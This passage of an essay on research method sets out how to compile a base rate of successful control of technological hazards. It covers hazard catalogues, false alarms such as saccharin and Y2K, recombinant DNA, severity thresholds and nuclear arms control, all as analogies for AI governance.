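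| Hoffman's treaty review | Researchers had measured a treaty's effects | 53 treaties | Towards problems on which governments agreed |

A great advantage of Lawless's rule is that journalists report a scare before they know whether the danger will prove real or whether anyone will deal with it. His pool therefore contains false alarms, failures and successes in roughly the proportions in which the press reported them. The sociologist Allan Mazur later used the list to check which alarms had been justified.

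Lawless excluded unsafe working conditions, nearly everything to do with national security, and routine problems such as transport accidents and industrial fires. A danger that falls mainly on workers, as asbestos did for decades, therefore qualifies only once it frightens the wider public, and most of the danger of nuclear war is left out. Another weakness is that Lawless chose 45 cases from more than 200 episodes without fixed criteria. He wanted the 45 to be representative, but nobody can tell whether the more dramatic stories were more likely to be chosen.

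The European Environment Agency came much closer to choosing cases by how they ended. *Twelve late lessons*, the penultimate chapter of its volume, explains that the editors asked the expert who wrote each case when the first credible warning came, what the authorities did about it, what the action or inaction cost, and what others could learn. For many of the fourteen hazards, effective action came years or decades after the warning, and for some it came more than a century after. The editors found relatively few clear examples of precaution, even after the need for a precautionary principle became explicit in the 1970s and 1980s.

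That scarcity owes a good deal to how the editors built the list. At least one case, on growth hormones for farm animals, deals with something the European Union did ban. Most of the others are what the agency calls false negatives, warnings that nobody acted on. The agency also searched for precautions that had later proved unnecessary but found none strong enough to include, according to *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, a report on the environmental news site edie. It left two possible cases for later, the dumping of sewage sludge in the North Sea and the Y2K bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. Y2K shows why such cases are hard to find. Programmers spent years repairing old software, so a quiet New Year could mean either that the danger was trivial or that they had removed it.

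The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) begins with Hansen and Tickner's chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, to fill what it called an acknowledged gap. The volume reports that unnecessary precautions are "few and far between" compared with neglected warnings. The next nine chapters cover neglected warnings, including those about lead in petrol, second-hand smoke and the insecticide DDT.

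A later paper that borrowed the title, *Late lessons from early warnings*, gives two reasons for the imbalance. The methods of health and environmental science make it easier to miss a real danger than to report a false one, and short-term economics and politics dominate decisions. Both reasons are plausible, but unnecessary precautions may also be hard to see, because a needless ban has no victims to count and gives researchers little reason to study the product again. The paper's reasons and this one would produce the same lopsided list, so we can't tell from the list which is right.

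The choice of experts may have added to the tilt. The biographies in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* show that two of the three authors on tributyltin, a poison in ship paint, worked for Greenpeace. David Gee, who initiated the volume and co-wrote its asbestos chapter, had been a director of Friends of the Earth. Other authors had been regulators. This is no reason to doubt their facts, and the volume itself warns that too much precaution can be expensive. But an industry lawyer asked for fourteen instructive cases would have chosen different ones. An article published by the Cambridge Network, a business association, complains that some of the responses went too far. Its examples are the blanket ban on asbestos, which makes it costly to remove old ceilings that contain very little of it, and the end of feeding waste food to pigs.

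Ozone depletion shows why a compiler who takes cases from a catalogue should judge their outcomes independently. The 2001 volume lists CFCs among the hazards on which governments acted too late, because the thinner ozone layer will cause thousands of extra skin cancers. Most people who argue from history consider ozone the great success. Both descriptions are accurate, so whether the case counts as a success in the base rate depends on the compiler's own test.

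AI Impacts' list has the opposite bias, toward events that people reacted to. Ten of its twelve events led to new rules or institutions, or to a retreat from the technology. The exceptions are extreme weather, whose effect on climate policy is unclear, and the possible laboratory origin of COVID-19, which has brought no significant change in policy. The ten-in-twelve share is a poor measure of how often people learn from disasters, because an event nobody reacted to would not have seemed like a warning sign. Leaded fuel, asbestos and tobacco are all missing, probably because they killed people gradually rather than in a single shocking event. Some of the reactions also had odd targets. According to the list, mad cow disease helped turn Europeans against genetically modified crops, which had nothing to do with the disease. AI Impacts acknowledges these limits and says that it did not check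 whether some of its sources were representative.

The same group has collected technologies that people chose not to pursue. Every entry is a case of restraint, so the list can't provide a base rate on its own, but it is a valuable supplement because the other catalogues tend to miss such cases.

### What a rate built on treaties leaves out

The treaty review is the most systematic of the four, and its rate is the easiest to misuse. In an account for Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for global democracy, Hoffman describes ten years of work in which the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records. They found 224 studies that had measured the effects of a treaty in numbers. Only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine, his co-author Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

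The studies measured different things, from child labour to trade flows, so the team converted every result to a common scale, the Z-statistic. This is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and a value far from zero means chance is unlikely to explain the result. They then combined the values for each policy area and checked whether the average was clearly different from zero.

Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security, the team found no measurable effect in the intended direction. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that studies even linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour and worse human rights practices. They suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties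 for the diplomatic credit, knowing that nothing will happen if they break them.

Outside trade and finance, the only design choice that seemed to help was enforcement, meaning penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's governing body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties negotiated by a small group of countries also tended to do better than those with hundreds of parties, perhaps because fewer countries had to agree on the text. Effects were larger when researchers measured them at signing than after the treaty had come into force. Poirier and Hoffman take this as a hint that the negotiations, with their publicity and contact between officials, may matter more than the law that follows.

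The team's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had already listed policy area, enforcement and the number of member countries among the subgroups to examine. That makes it less likely that the team stumbled on the patterns and explained them afterwards. But planning the comparisons doesn't remove another weakness in the finding on enforcement. Governments choose which treaties to sign, and they may accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply. If so, the treaties with enforcement would have worked without it. Collier and Mahoney describe the same problem in research on school integration, where children were not assigned to integrated schools at random because parents had often chosen the schools.

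A finding of "no measurable effect" also doesn't show that a treaty failed. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties may lack rigorous studies. A Z-statistic depends on the size of a study as well as the size of the effect, so an average of Z-statistics does not measure how much harm the treaties prevented. An average for environmental treaties can also hide a striking success. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2021) found that the Montreal Protocol's limits on CFCs led to a substantial increase in research and innovation on substitutes.

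The deeper problem for a base rate is that the sample counts treaties rather than hazards. A danger can grow even when a treaty meets its aims, or fade without any treaty. Many of the 53 treaties have nothing to do with dangerous technology. They are also a tiny and unusual sample of the 250,000 or more that exist, because a treaty was included only if a researcher had thought it worth measuring and had the data to do so.

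Treaties also leave out much of what people do about hazards. Of the seven hazards that dominate arguments about AI, countries dealt with leaded fuel and asbestos mainly through national law, and with recombinant DNA through laboratory guidelines. A list compiled from treaties would probably miss all three, which include one of the clearest successes and one of the clearest failures.

### A procedure for building the pool

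A catalogue is a suitable starting point if its entry rule could have been applied before anyone knew how the hazards ended, and Lawless's meets that test. The compiler could sensibly start with his larger pool of more than 200 episodes, extend it past the 1970s by searching newspapers in the same way, and put back workplace and security hazards. The European agency's volumes and AI Impacts' list can then supply candidates that the press missed, as long as the compiler records the source of each one.

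The next step is to look for hazards that were stopped before they did much harm. Sources include records of medicines that regulators refused to approve and products that companies withdrew before sale, as well as AI Impacts' collection of technologies not pursued. A drug that fails its safety tests harms few people and makes no headlines, but it belongs in the pool as much as thalidomide does if it could have done similar damage.

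To find hazards that drew no warning, the compiler needs to work back from the harm to its cause. Death registers and compensation records are good places to begin. The European agency regards CFCs before 1974 as a case of real ignorance, since nobody had thought that such harmless-looking gases could damage the ozone layer. The same is true of DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women and that harmed their children years later. This search selects on the outcome, because it can find only hazards that went badly. The compiler should therefore mark these cases and calculate the rate with and without them.

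Two independent searches can also be used to estimate how many hazards both missed. Ecologists use this method to count fish in a lake. Suppose one search finds 40 hazards, another finds 30, and 12 appear in both. The second search found 12 of the first one's 40, or 30 per cent, so its 30 hazards are probably about 30 per cent of the total, which would be about 100. Together the searches found 58 hazards and missed about 42. The true number missed is likely to be higher, because famous hazards turn up in every search and make the overlap too large. Once the outcomes are known, doing the same calculation separately for successes and failures gives a rough idea of how much harder the successes were to find.

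Throughout, the compiler logs every candidate with the reason for keeping or dropping it. Hoffman's team worked in a similar way when they cut 24,096 records to 224 studies and then to 82. Ideally the person who keeps the log does not score the outcomes, and finishes before anyone else does. A few lines might look like this:

| Candidate | Found in | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | European Environment Agency; AI Impacts | Keep | Has its own route to mass harm |
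| Growth hormones for farm animals | European Environment Agency | Keep for now | Experts dispute the danger |
| Y2K bug | edie | Keep for now | Possible false alarm |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, 1989 | AI Impacts | Drop | A single accident; the hazard would be oil transport |
| Willowbrook hepatitis study, which infected disabled children | AI Impacts | Drop | Abuse by researchers at one school, with no route to mass harm |

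Some of these decisions are debatable. A reader who thinks unethical medical research is a separate hazard can see where the compiler dropped Willowbrook, then add it back and recalculate.

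## Separating real hazards from false alarms

If candidates for the base rate are collected without regard to how they turned out, they will include warnings about dangers that never existed. The compiler has to decide whether to count these as hazards that people managed. Each one counted raises the success rate, because a harmless thing causes no mass harm however people manage it.

Counting false alarms as successes can greatly inflate the base rate. If a share *f* of the warnings are false alarms and people control a share *s* of the real hazards, the calculated rate is *f* + (1 − *f*) × *s* instead of *s*. For example, if 40 of 100 warnings are false and people control half of the 60 real hazards, the rate is 70 per cent instead of 50. If people control none of the 60, it is 40 per cent instead of zero.

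The opposite mistake, treating a quiet ending as proof that the danger was never real, does more damage. Of the same 100 warnings, 70 end quietly, 40 because there was no danger and 30 because people dealt with it. A compiler who makes this mistake will throw out all 70, keep the 30 failures and report a success rate of zero. This is another form of selection on the outcome. The compiler needs evidence other than the quiet ending to tell a danger that people prevented from one that never existed.

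### When a non-event counts

Political scientists face the same difficulty when they try to explain rare events. To explain why revolutions happen, they must also look at countries that had none, and almost every country in almost every year had none. Theda Skocpol left the United States in 1900 out of her study of social revolutions, and few readers would have wanted it included. In *The Possibility Principle*, Mahoney and Goertz (2004) advise researchers to count a non-event only where the event was possible.

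A harmless technology fits the claim that people control every dangerous technology, but it gives that claim no real support. An old puzzle in the philosophy of science involves the same problem. "All ravens are black" means the same as "everything that is not black is not a raven", so a white shoe fits the claim as well as a black raven does, but hardly anyone thinks we learn about ravens from a white shoe.

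Mahoney and Goertz turn the principle into two rules. Under the rule of inclusion, a case is relevant if at least one suspected cause is present and makes the event more likely. Under the rule of exclusion, a case is irrelevant if a known condition rules the event out, even if the rule of inclusion would count it as relevant.

For hazards, the event in question is mass harm. A chemical that millions of people inhale and an organism that can spread by itself both meet the rule of inclusion, because wide exposure and self-replication make mass harm more likely. But a case is excluded if physics or biology rules out that harm, however many people the technology reaches.

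The clearest example comes from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Some of its physicists worried that a single explosion might set the atmosphere on fire and end all life on Earth. A bomb's heat easily meets the rule of inclusion. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* gives two accounts of what the physicists concluded. In 1959 the novelist Pearl S. Buck reported that Arthur Compton, who led one of the project's laboratories, had told her he would have stopped if the chance were more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, said in 1976 that there had never been any such probability and that ignition was "simply impossible".

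If Bethe was right, the first bomb test carried no risk of burning the atmosphere, so it falls under the rule of exclusion. The physicists were right to check, but they found no hazard that needed managing.

Most cases are less clear, because "possible" is a matter of degree. In 1999 press reports suggested that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might destroy the planet. A committee of physicists answered that cosmic rays had struck the Moon throughout its existence without destroying it. From this they calculated upper limits on the risk that ranged from one in 100,000 down to two in 100 billion, depending on the assumptions. The true chance could be anywhere below these limits, and may well be zero. Another physicist, Adrian Kent, still objected to his colleagues treating such limits as reassuring. A chance of two in 100 million over the collider's ten years would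 mean 120 expected deaths, and he doubted that anyone would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people.

Kent makes a good point about whether to run the experiment, but it has little bearing on a base rate. A hazard so unlikely to be real is almost no evidence of how well people control real ones.

Mahoney and Goertz tell researchers to choose, for each cause that varies by degree, a threshold above which they will treat the event as possible, and to justify the choice. On a scale from 0 to 1 they often set it above 0.5, but accept a lower threshold if a high one would exclude too many cases. A researcher who tried this in a study of economic nationalism and government intervention complains in *Appendix F*, a note on method, that any such threshold is subjective. Setting it at the median and then at the average excluded hardly any cases, and a higher threshold might have excluded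 useful ones. The researcher also thinks irrelevant cases do limited harm, because they make a real relationship between cause and effect look weaker than it is, so one that still appears can be trusted.

That last argument is reasonable for research on causes but doesn't apply to base rates. Irrelevant cases make a correlation harder to detect, whereas false alarms always raise a success rate. The complaint about subjectivity does apply, and the best answer is to publish the criterion for separating real hazards from false alarms and show how changing it affects the success rate.

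### How often warnings prove false

Allan Mazur made the most direct attempt to sort real dangers from false ones in *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004). He took 31 health warnings from Lawless's collection, dating from 1948 to 1971, and used about thirty years of later research to decide which had been right. They included warnings about DDT, nuclear weapons tests, contraceptive pills and the fluoride added to drinking water. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not. He expected objections, since experts disagree about nearly every alarm and critics could call any verdict political.

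So 42 per cent of these warnings were false alarms. With only 31 cases, chance alone could move that figure by about 17 percentage points either way, but even the low end of that range would badly distort a base rate. If people controlled half of the 18 real hazards and someone counted all 13 false alarms as successes, the rate would be 71 per cent (22 in 31) instead of 50 per cent.

Mazur then looked for signs that could have separated the two groups at the time. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the book by the journalist J. W. Anderson, describes three findings:

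- Warnings that reached the press as ordinary research from a recognised scientific institution proved true more than twice as often as those from government officials or campaigners.
- Warnings that appeared in isolation proved true more often than those that came when the news was already full of other health scares.
- Hype made no difference. Warnings that sources or journalists pushed hard were no more and no less likely to be valid than those with routine coverage.

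DDT was hard to classify by these signs. Rachel Carson, whose *Silent Spring* (1962) made the danger famous, had scientific training but wrote as a journalist and a citizen. Her readers also remembered the cranberry scare of 1959, over a weedkiller that officials suspected of causing cancer, and the thalidomide disaster. Mazur judged the cranberry scare a false alarm, but thalidomide, a drug, did cause severe birth defects.

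Where later research has settled whether a danger was real, it is a much better guide than signs such as the standing of whoever raised the alarm. Where it hasn't, someone compiling a base rate can fall back on the signs, which at least don't depend on how the hazard ended.

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) started instead with dangers that critics of regulation had dismissed. For *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, they searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases in which governments had supposedly regulated a harmless activity, and found 88. Hansen and Tickner later updated the work in a chapter on false alarms for the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*.

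Hansen and Tickner define a regulatory false positive as a case in which regulators suspected a risk and took measures against it, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label, but later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. They took the phrase from a scale that climate scientists use, on which high confidence begins at 67 per cent. To judge the evidence, they relied first on reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then on national reviews, and on individual papers only if there was nothing better. If the reviews conflicted, they tended not to count the case as a false positive.

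Only four of the 88 cases passed. The table below gives counts of the verdicts in the authors' full list, and its last column applies them to a base rate.

| Verdict | Cases | Example | Treatment in a base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain | Keep |
| Jury still out | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours | Give partial weight |
| Alarm that regulators never acted on | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism | Judge again: some are false alarms |
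| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power | Keep if one of its other dangers is real |
| Removing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat | Keep if the first risk was real |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin | Drop |

Nitrites show why a compiler shouldn't rely on critics alone to identify false alarms. These preservatives stop the growth of bacteria that cause botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning, but can turn into chemicals that cause cancer. Critics called the alarm of the 1970s one of the greatest unfounded health scares. American officials decided against a ban. They made producers use less nitrite and add vitamin C or a similar compound to block the harmful reaction, and they checked the bacon. Within twenty years the average amount left in cured meat had fallen by four-fifths, and the protection against botulism remained. Nitrites therefore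 look like a well-managed hazard, and dropping them as a false alarm would leave a success out of the base rate.

Critics had also counted ozone depletion, global warming, and lung cancer from second-hand smoke as needless scares. Hansen and Tickner judged all three real. They suggest that some industries claim over-regulation as a deliberate strategy, and cite leaked documents about recruiting scientists to cast doubt on risks.

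The four cases that passed are an odd group. In one, a new flu virus made twelve soldiers ill at Fort Dix, New Jersey, in 1976, and one of them died. Because it resembled the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and officials suspended the programme after about 40 million people had been vaccinated because the vaccine appeared to cause a rare nerve disease. In another, the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 because it expected a fungal disease, southern corn leaf blight, to ruin much of the crop for a second year. The disease returned but was much milder, probably because the weather had changed.

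Influenza and crop diseases are real hazards, and officials were wrong about one particular year, so neither case is a false alarm about a technology. That leaves saccharin and food irradiation. Saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats, but the mechanism does not appear to operate in people. Expert reviews since the early 1980s have found irradiated food safe to eat, though Hansen and Tickner limit this finding to consumers because they could not rule out dangers to workers in irradiation plants.

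In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) welcomed the idea of the study but thought its criteria labelled many uncertain risks as real. For example, he said the study treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and disputed statistical links as known causes. It also counted a risk as real because nobody had found a safe level of exposure. He argued that such criteria could class even a non-existent risk as real, which might explain why the study found so few false positives.

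Hansen and his co-authors replied in the same issue of the journal. In the 2013 chapter, Hansen and Tickner concede that reading the evidence is partly subjective and that other researchers might sort the 88 cases slightly differently. They say they made their method as open as possible so that others could repeat it, and they remain confident that genuine false positives are few.

Cox has a point about individual verdicts, and the defence addresses it only in general terms. But the number of false positives depends at least as much on the 32 cases with no settled verdict. The authors required strong evidence of safety before calling an alarm false, and such evidence is scarce. By their account, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not a cause of cancer in people. If half of the 32 open cases proved harmless, the number of false positives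 would rise from four to as many as 20, so four is better read as a minimum.

The definition also leaves out every false alarm that regulators ignored. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. Large studies found no link, and health agencies kept recommending the vaccine throughout. Hansen and colleagues don't count the case because nobody regulated the vaccine in response, but for a base rate it is as much a false alarm as saccharin. Other hazards that regulators ignored were real, such as the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many of the women who used it.

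The two studies therefore classify some of the same warnings differently. Mazur judged the cranberry scare false, while Hansen and Tickner consider it unresolved. They attribute seven of their 88 alleged false positives to Mazur's book but don't accept any of the seven as false positives. They consider one of them, mercury in fish, a real risk.

However, 4 in 88 and 13 in 31 measure different things, so they should not be treated as rival estimates of how often alarms are false. Mazur's 31 are health warnings that made the news, whether or not anyone acted on them. The 88 are cases in which critics had already accused governments of over-regulating, so that figure measures how often one group of reviewers agreed with the critics. Adding warnings that governments neglected would change Mazur's share but not the other, because a neglected warning can't be a case of over-regulation. Neither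 figure gives the share of false alarms among all warnings. The publisher of Mazur's book quotes a reviewer who noted that nobody had made a comparable study of warnings that went unheeded and later proved true.

### Recombinant DNA, a success or a false alarm

Of the seven hazards people usually cite in arguments about AI, recombinant DNA is the most likely to have been a false alarm. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues combined DNA from a cancer-causing virus with DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, but other biologists persuaded him to stop because they feared the altered bacteria might escape from the laboratory and spread.

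The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, then formed a committee chaired by Berg. In 1974 the committee asked biologists to pause certain kinds of recombinant DNA experiment. Some disagreed, but AI Impacts reports that they kept to the pause.

In 1975 scientists, lawyers and policymakers met at Asilomar to decide whether to end the pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed that most of the research should resume under strict guidelines, but that experiments with highly pathogenic organisms or toxic genes should not go ahead. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made the guidelines a condition of its grants. Over the following decades the experiments proved mostly safe, and the authorities gradually relaxed many of the rules.

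Biologists at the time could not calculate the danger the way the Manhattan Project's physicists had, because they had no theory to predict how an altered bacterium would behave. In 2007 Berg said that the scientists had "overestimated the risks", but that they had no data and their caution had been sensible. In 2015 he said that the committee's members had privately thought the experiments carried little or no risk, though none of them could say the risk was zero.

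People who cite the case as good management have good reasons. The scientists acted before anyone was hurt and without waiting for a law, even though doing so set back their own careers somewhat. They set strict rules when they knew little and loosened them as they learned more. This is roughly what we would have wanted them to do if the danger had been real.

However, that praise is for the process, and a base rate of successful management counts outcomes. If there was nothing to manage, careless management would have had the same outcome. The best evidence on whether there was a real hazard comes from the relaxation of the guidelines. If the rules had been keeping the public safe, looser rules and far more experiments should eventually have brought trouble. A period without trouble under strict controls could mean that the controls worked or that the experiments were harmless, but decades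 without trouble after the controls loosened fit the second explanation much better.

This evidence is limited because Berg was one participant looking back after more than thirty years, and people tend to remember having been less worried once a fear has passed. The authorities also relaxed the rules without abolishing them. And the later record doesn't show that the experiments the conference wanted to forbid would have been safe. Making a dangerous pathogen more dangerous could cause mass harm in a different way from ordinary gene splicing, and governments could control one well and the other badly. Under the counting rule for hazards, it is therefore a separate case, and its outcome is still unknown.

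Mazur's signs are inconclusive here. The warning came from leading scientists at respected institutions, which usually points to a real danger. But they had no data, so the warning was not a report of research findings.

Both readings are partly right, since the scientists handled their uncertainty well and ordinary gene splicing was probably never a serious danger. The case is useful evidence that researchers in a small field can agree to pause and then keep the agreement, but weak evidence that people can contain a technology that would otherwise kill on a large scale.

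### Keeping, dropping or weighting a case

A quiet ending is weaker evidence of good control when the danger is less likely to have been real. Suppose people are either good at control and manage 90 per cent of real hazards, or poor at it and manage 30 per cent. A false alarm ends quietly either way. The last column in the table shows how many times more likely a quiet ending is if people are good at control than if they are poor at it.

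| Chance that the danger was real | Quiet ending if people are good at control | Quiet ending if people are poor at control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 30% | 3.0 |
| 50% | 95% | 65% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 99% | 93% | 1.06 |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |

Each figure in the middle columns is the chance that there was no hazard plus the chance that there was one and people controlled it. If a hazard had an even chance of being real, the probability of a quiet ending under poor control is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. A quiet ending triples the odds that people are good at control if the hazard was certainly real, but barely changes them if the hazard had a 10 per cent chance of being real.

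A workable rule uses the same bar of 67 per cent in both directions, which goes some way to meet Cox's objection:

1. Keep a case at full weight if the evidence gives at least 67 per cent confidence that the technology could have done the harm people feared.
2. Drop it if there is at least 67 per cent confidence that it could not.
3. Give anything in between a weight equal to the estimated chance that the danger was real.

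Evidence that a hazard was real must not depend on whether anyone controlled it. Laboratory work on how the harm happens meets this standard, as does experience in places that had no controls or after the controls ended, but an absence of victims while controls were in force does not. Ozone depletion qualifies as real because, before the treaty took effect, chemists had worked out how CFCs destroy ozone and scientists had measured the hole over Antarctica. For the Y2K bug, the person compiling the base rate would look at computers whose owners had repaired nothing.

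The rate is the total weight of the successes divided by the total weight of all the cases. Suppose ten hazards were certainly real and people controlled six of them, and four quiet cases each have a 40 per cent chance of having been real. The four add 1.6 to both totals, so the rate is 7.6 divided by 11.6, or 66 per cent. Leaving them out gives 60 per cent, and counting them fully gives 71 per cent.

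A hazard that caused mass harm always gets full weight, because the harm proves the danger was real. Only hazards that caused no mass harm can lose weight, so each doubt about whether one was really dangerous lowers the success rate. A pessimist could abuse this by doubting every success. It therefore makes sense for the person who sets the weights not to know which way they will move the result, and for the compiler to publish two rates, one that counts the doubtful cases in full and one that leaves them out.

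False alarms should be left out of the base rate even when the response to them did harm. The 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign cost well over $100 million, and the vaccine probably killed some of the people who took it. Those are reasons to criticise the decision, but they don't show that people failed to control a dangerous technology. False alarms belong in a separate count of how often governments overreact.

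This rule excludes ordinary recombinant DNA research from the main count, because Berg's remarks and the long safe record under looser rules together make it more than 67 per cent likely that the feared epidemic was never possible. A compiler who trusts that record less might give the case a weight of 0.4. Excluding the case changes the rough tally from three successes in seven to two in six. The experiments on dangerous pathogens enter the pool as an unresolved case.

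## Setting a threshold for severity

Removing false alarms from the candidate pool still leaves real hazards of very different sizes. Nitrites in bacon and nuclear war are both real dangers, but how officials handled bacon is poor evidence of how they would handle a technology that might kill millions. A severity threshold removes the small hazards. Whoever compiles the base rate can apply it to the harm a hazard caused or to its prospective severity, which is the worst harm that informed people could reasonably expect when the warning was given.

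### Harm done and harm expected

Harm done is much easier to measure, but it doesn't work as a criterion for including hazards. Suppose 20 hazards could each have killed ten million people, and people controlled 12 of them early. A compiler who includes only hazards that killed at least a million loses those 12 and keeps only the eight that people failed to control in time. The rate of timely control is then zero, no matter how many other hazards people controlled early. A lower threshold would still exclude the best-managed hazards first, because fewer people die when action comes earlier.

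Prospective severity avoids this problem, since later success cannot change a forecast already written down. But forecasts depend on who made them and when. In September 1933 Rutherford would have rated the danger from nuclear chain reactions at zero, and within a day Szilard would have rated it very high.

Even people who took the danger of nuclear weapons seriously kept revising their estimates of how severe it was. The letter that Szilard drafted and Albert Einstein signed in August 1939 warned President Roosevelt that a single bomb, brought in by boat, might destroy a port. In 1949 a panel of scientific advisers to the American government opposed building the hydrogen bomb, partly because it could become a weapon of genocide. In 1983 atmospheric scientists calculated that smoke from burning cities might darken and cool the planet, which would put people far from any war at risk of famine.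 Losing a port might mean a few hundred thousand deaths, and losing the world's harvests could mean billions. If the threshold is ten million deaths, nuclear weapons fall below it based on the 1939 letter and above it based on the later documents.

Estimates of a hazard's severity can also fall over time, as Berg's did for recombinant DNA. A compiler using his 2007 remarks would rate the hazard far lower than one using his committee's 1974 call for a pause. Freitas-Groff's list of frightening inventions has a related weakness, because he imagined the fears himself in 2023.

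### Recording what people expected

The best protection is to take the estimates only from documents of the period, by a procedure that the compiler fixes in advance:

1. Find the date of the first credible warning, when someone with the expertise to judge published a mechanism for the harm or a measurement of it.
2. Collect documents from the next five years or so, such as scientific papers, committee reports, parliamentary hearings and company memos. Include some by people who doubted the danger, and leave out memoirs and later interviews.
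3. Copy from each document the passage on the worst outcome its author took seriously, and convert it to a rough scale: thousands of deaths, hundreds of thousands, millions, tens of millions, or a large share of humanity.
4. Use the middle estimate as the rating, and keep the lowest and highest beside it.
5. Repeat this if a later discovery changes the picture, as the hydrogen bomb did, but stop once people have the hazard under control or it has caused mass harm.

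The middle estimate is safer than the highest, which would let one alarmist push any hazard over the threshold, or the lowest, which would let a manufacturer keep its own product off the list. Ideally, the person who converts the passages to the scale doesn't know which hazard they describe, although almost any reader would recognise an atomic bomb.

The fifth step introduces a small bias. If people control a hazard early, its rating has less time to rise, so a few successes may stay below the threshold while comparable failures pass it. The compiler can check for this by also calculating the rate from first ratings alone. Hazards that drew no warning, such as DES, have no forecast to copy, so their rating has to start from the first report of harm and include the damage already done, which makes it partly a measure of actual harm.

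### How a cut-off changes a count

The base rate of catastrophes depends heavily on the severity threshold. For a survey of historical catastrophes, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and compared each death toll with the world population at the time. Eleven events since 1500 killed at least 1 per cent of humanity within a decade, which gives a base rate of about 2 per cent a year. With a threshold of 10 per cent of humanity, the base rate falls to about 0.2 per cent a year.

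| Share of humanity killed | Rate per year | Expected number in 500 years | Chance of at least one in 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% or more | 8% | 40 | 88% |
| 1% or more | 2% | 10 | 40% |
| 10% or more | 0.2% | 1 | 5% |

The estimated rate of disasters that kill 10 per cent of humanity rests on very little evidence. Only about one such disaster is expected in five centuries, too few to measure the rate directly, so Steinhardt estimated it from a pattern in the rest of the data, in which a catastrophe ten times as deadly is about a tenth as common. The pattern fails for smaller events. It predicts a 20 per cent yearly chance of a disaster that kills 0.1 per cent of humanity, but he found only 8 per cent, perhaps because many smaller disasters went unrecorded.

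The starting date also affects the base rate. The recorded rate jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which better farming should have made rarer. Steinhardt suspects that the jumps reflect better records. The period since about 1960 has been unusually calm, so counting from 1850 would give a very different rate than counting from 1960, even with the same lists.

None of this measures how well people manage hazards. The 11 catastrophes could have come from 11 hazards, all mismanaged, or from 1,100 hazards of which people controlled 99 per cent. Calculating a success rate would also require counting the epidemics that quarantine stopped and the wars that diplomats prevented, and estimating how severe each would have been. The survey also provides little evidence about technology, because Steinhardt looked at technological disasters but left them out, as their tolls were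 so much smaller. When he forecast catastrophes for the next 25 years, he started from the 5 per cent in the table and added 10 percentage points for AI based on his own judgement, not the count.

### Steady tolls and rare disasters

Steinhardt's events are sudden, at least by the standards of history. A hazard that kills at a constant rate is easily left out of such a list. Tobacco kills close to 1 per cent of humanity over ten years, but no list of wars, famines and epidemics would include it because it is not an event.

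The opposite kind of hazard kills almost nobody for a long time and might then kill on an enormous scale. A hazard that kills five million people every year is, on average, as deadly as one with a 0.1 per cent chance each year of killing five billion. But after 50 years the steady hazard has killed 250 million people, while the rare one has a 95 per cent chance of having killed nobody. Governments get fresh evidence about the steady hazard every year, whether or not they use it, but they may have no failures to learn from with the rare one before it kills billions.

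A single severity score hides this difference, so the compiler should record two numbers for each hazard: the expected toll in an ordinary year and the toll of the worst single event that people thought possible. Which number the threshold applies to depends on the question. Someone who worries that AI might slowly damage public health can use the yearly toll, but someone who worries about a global catastrophe needs the worst-event toll. Among the seven standard cases, nuclear weapons are the best match for a global catastrophe.

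### Nuclear weapons as the full case

Fear of nuclear war quickly led to ambitious proposals. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews studies of the years from 1944 to 1951, when the physicist Niels Bohr appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt and the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. Under these proposals, states would have handed nuclear technology to an international body with a monopoly on dangerous work. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, which it saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

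Narrower agreements did better. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests above ground, under water and in space, though the nuclear powers kept testing underground. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 committed most other states not to build nuclear weapons. According to one study in Hatz's review, the NPT became possible only when the two superpowers could destroy each other and both saw an interest in keeping other states from getting the weapons. Later treaties limited American and Russian arsenals, and the total number of warheads fell after the Cold War.

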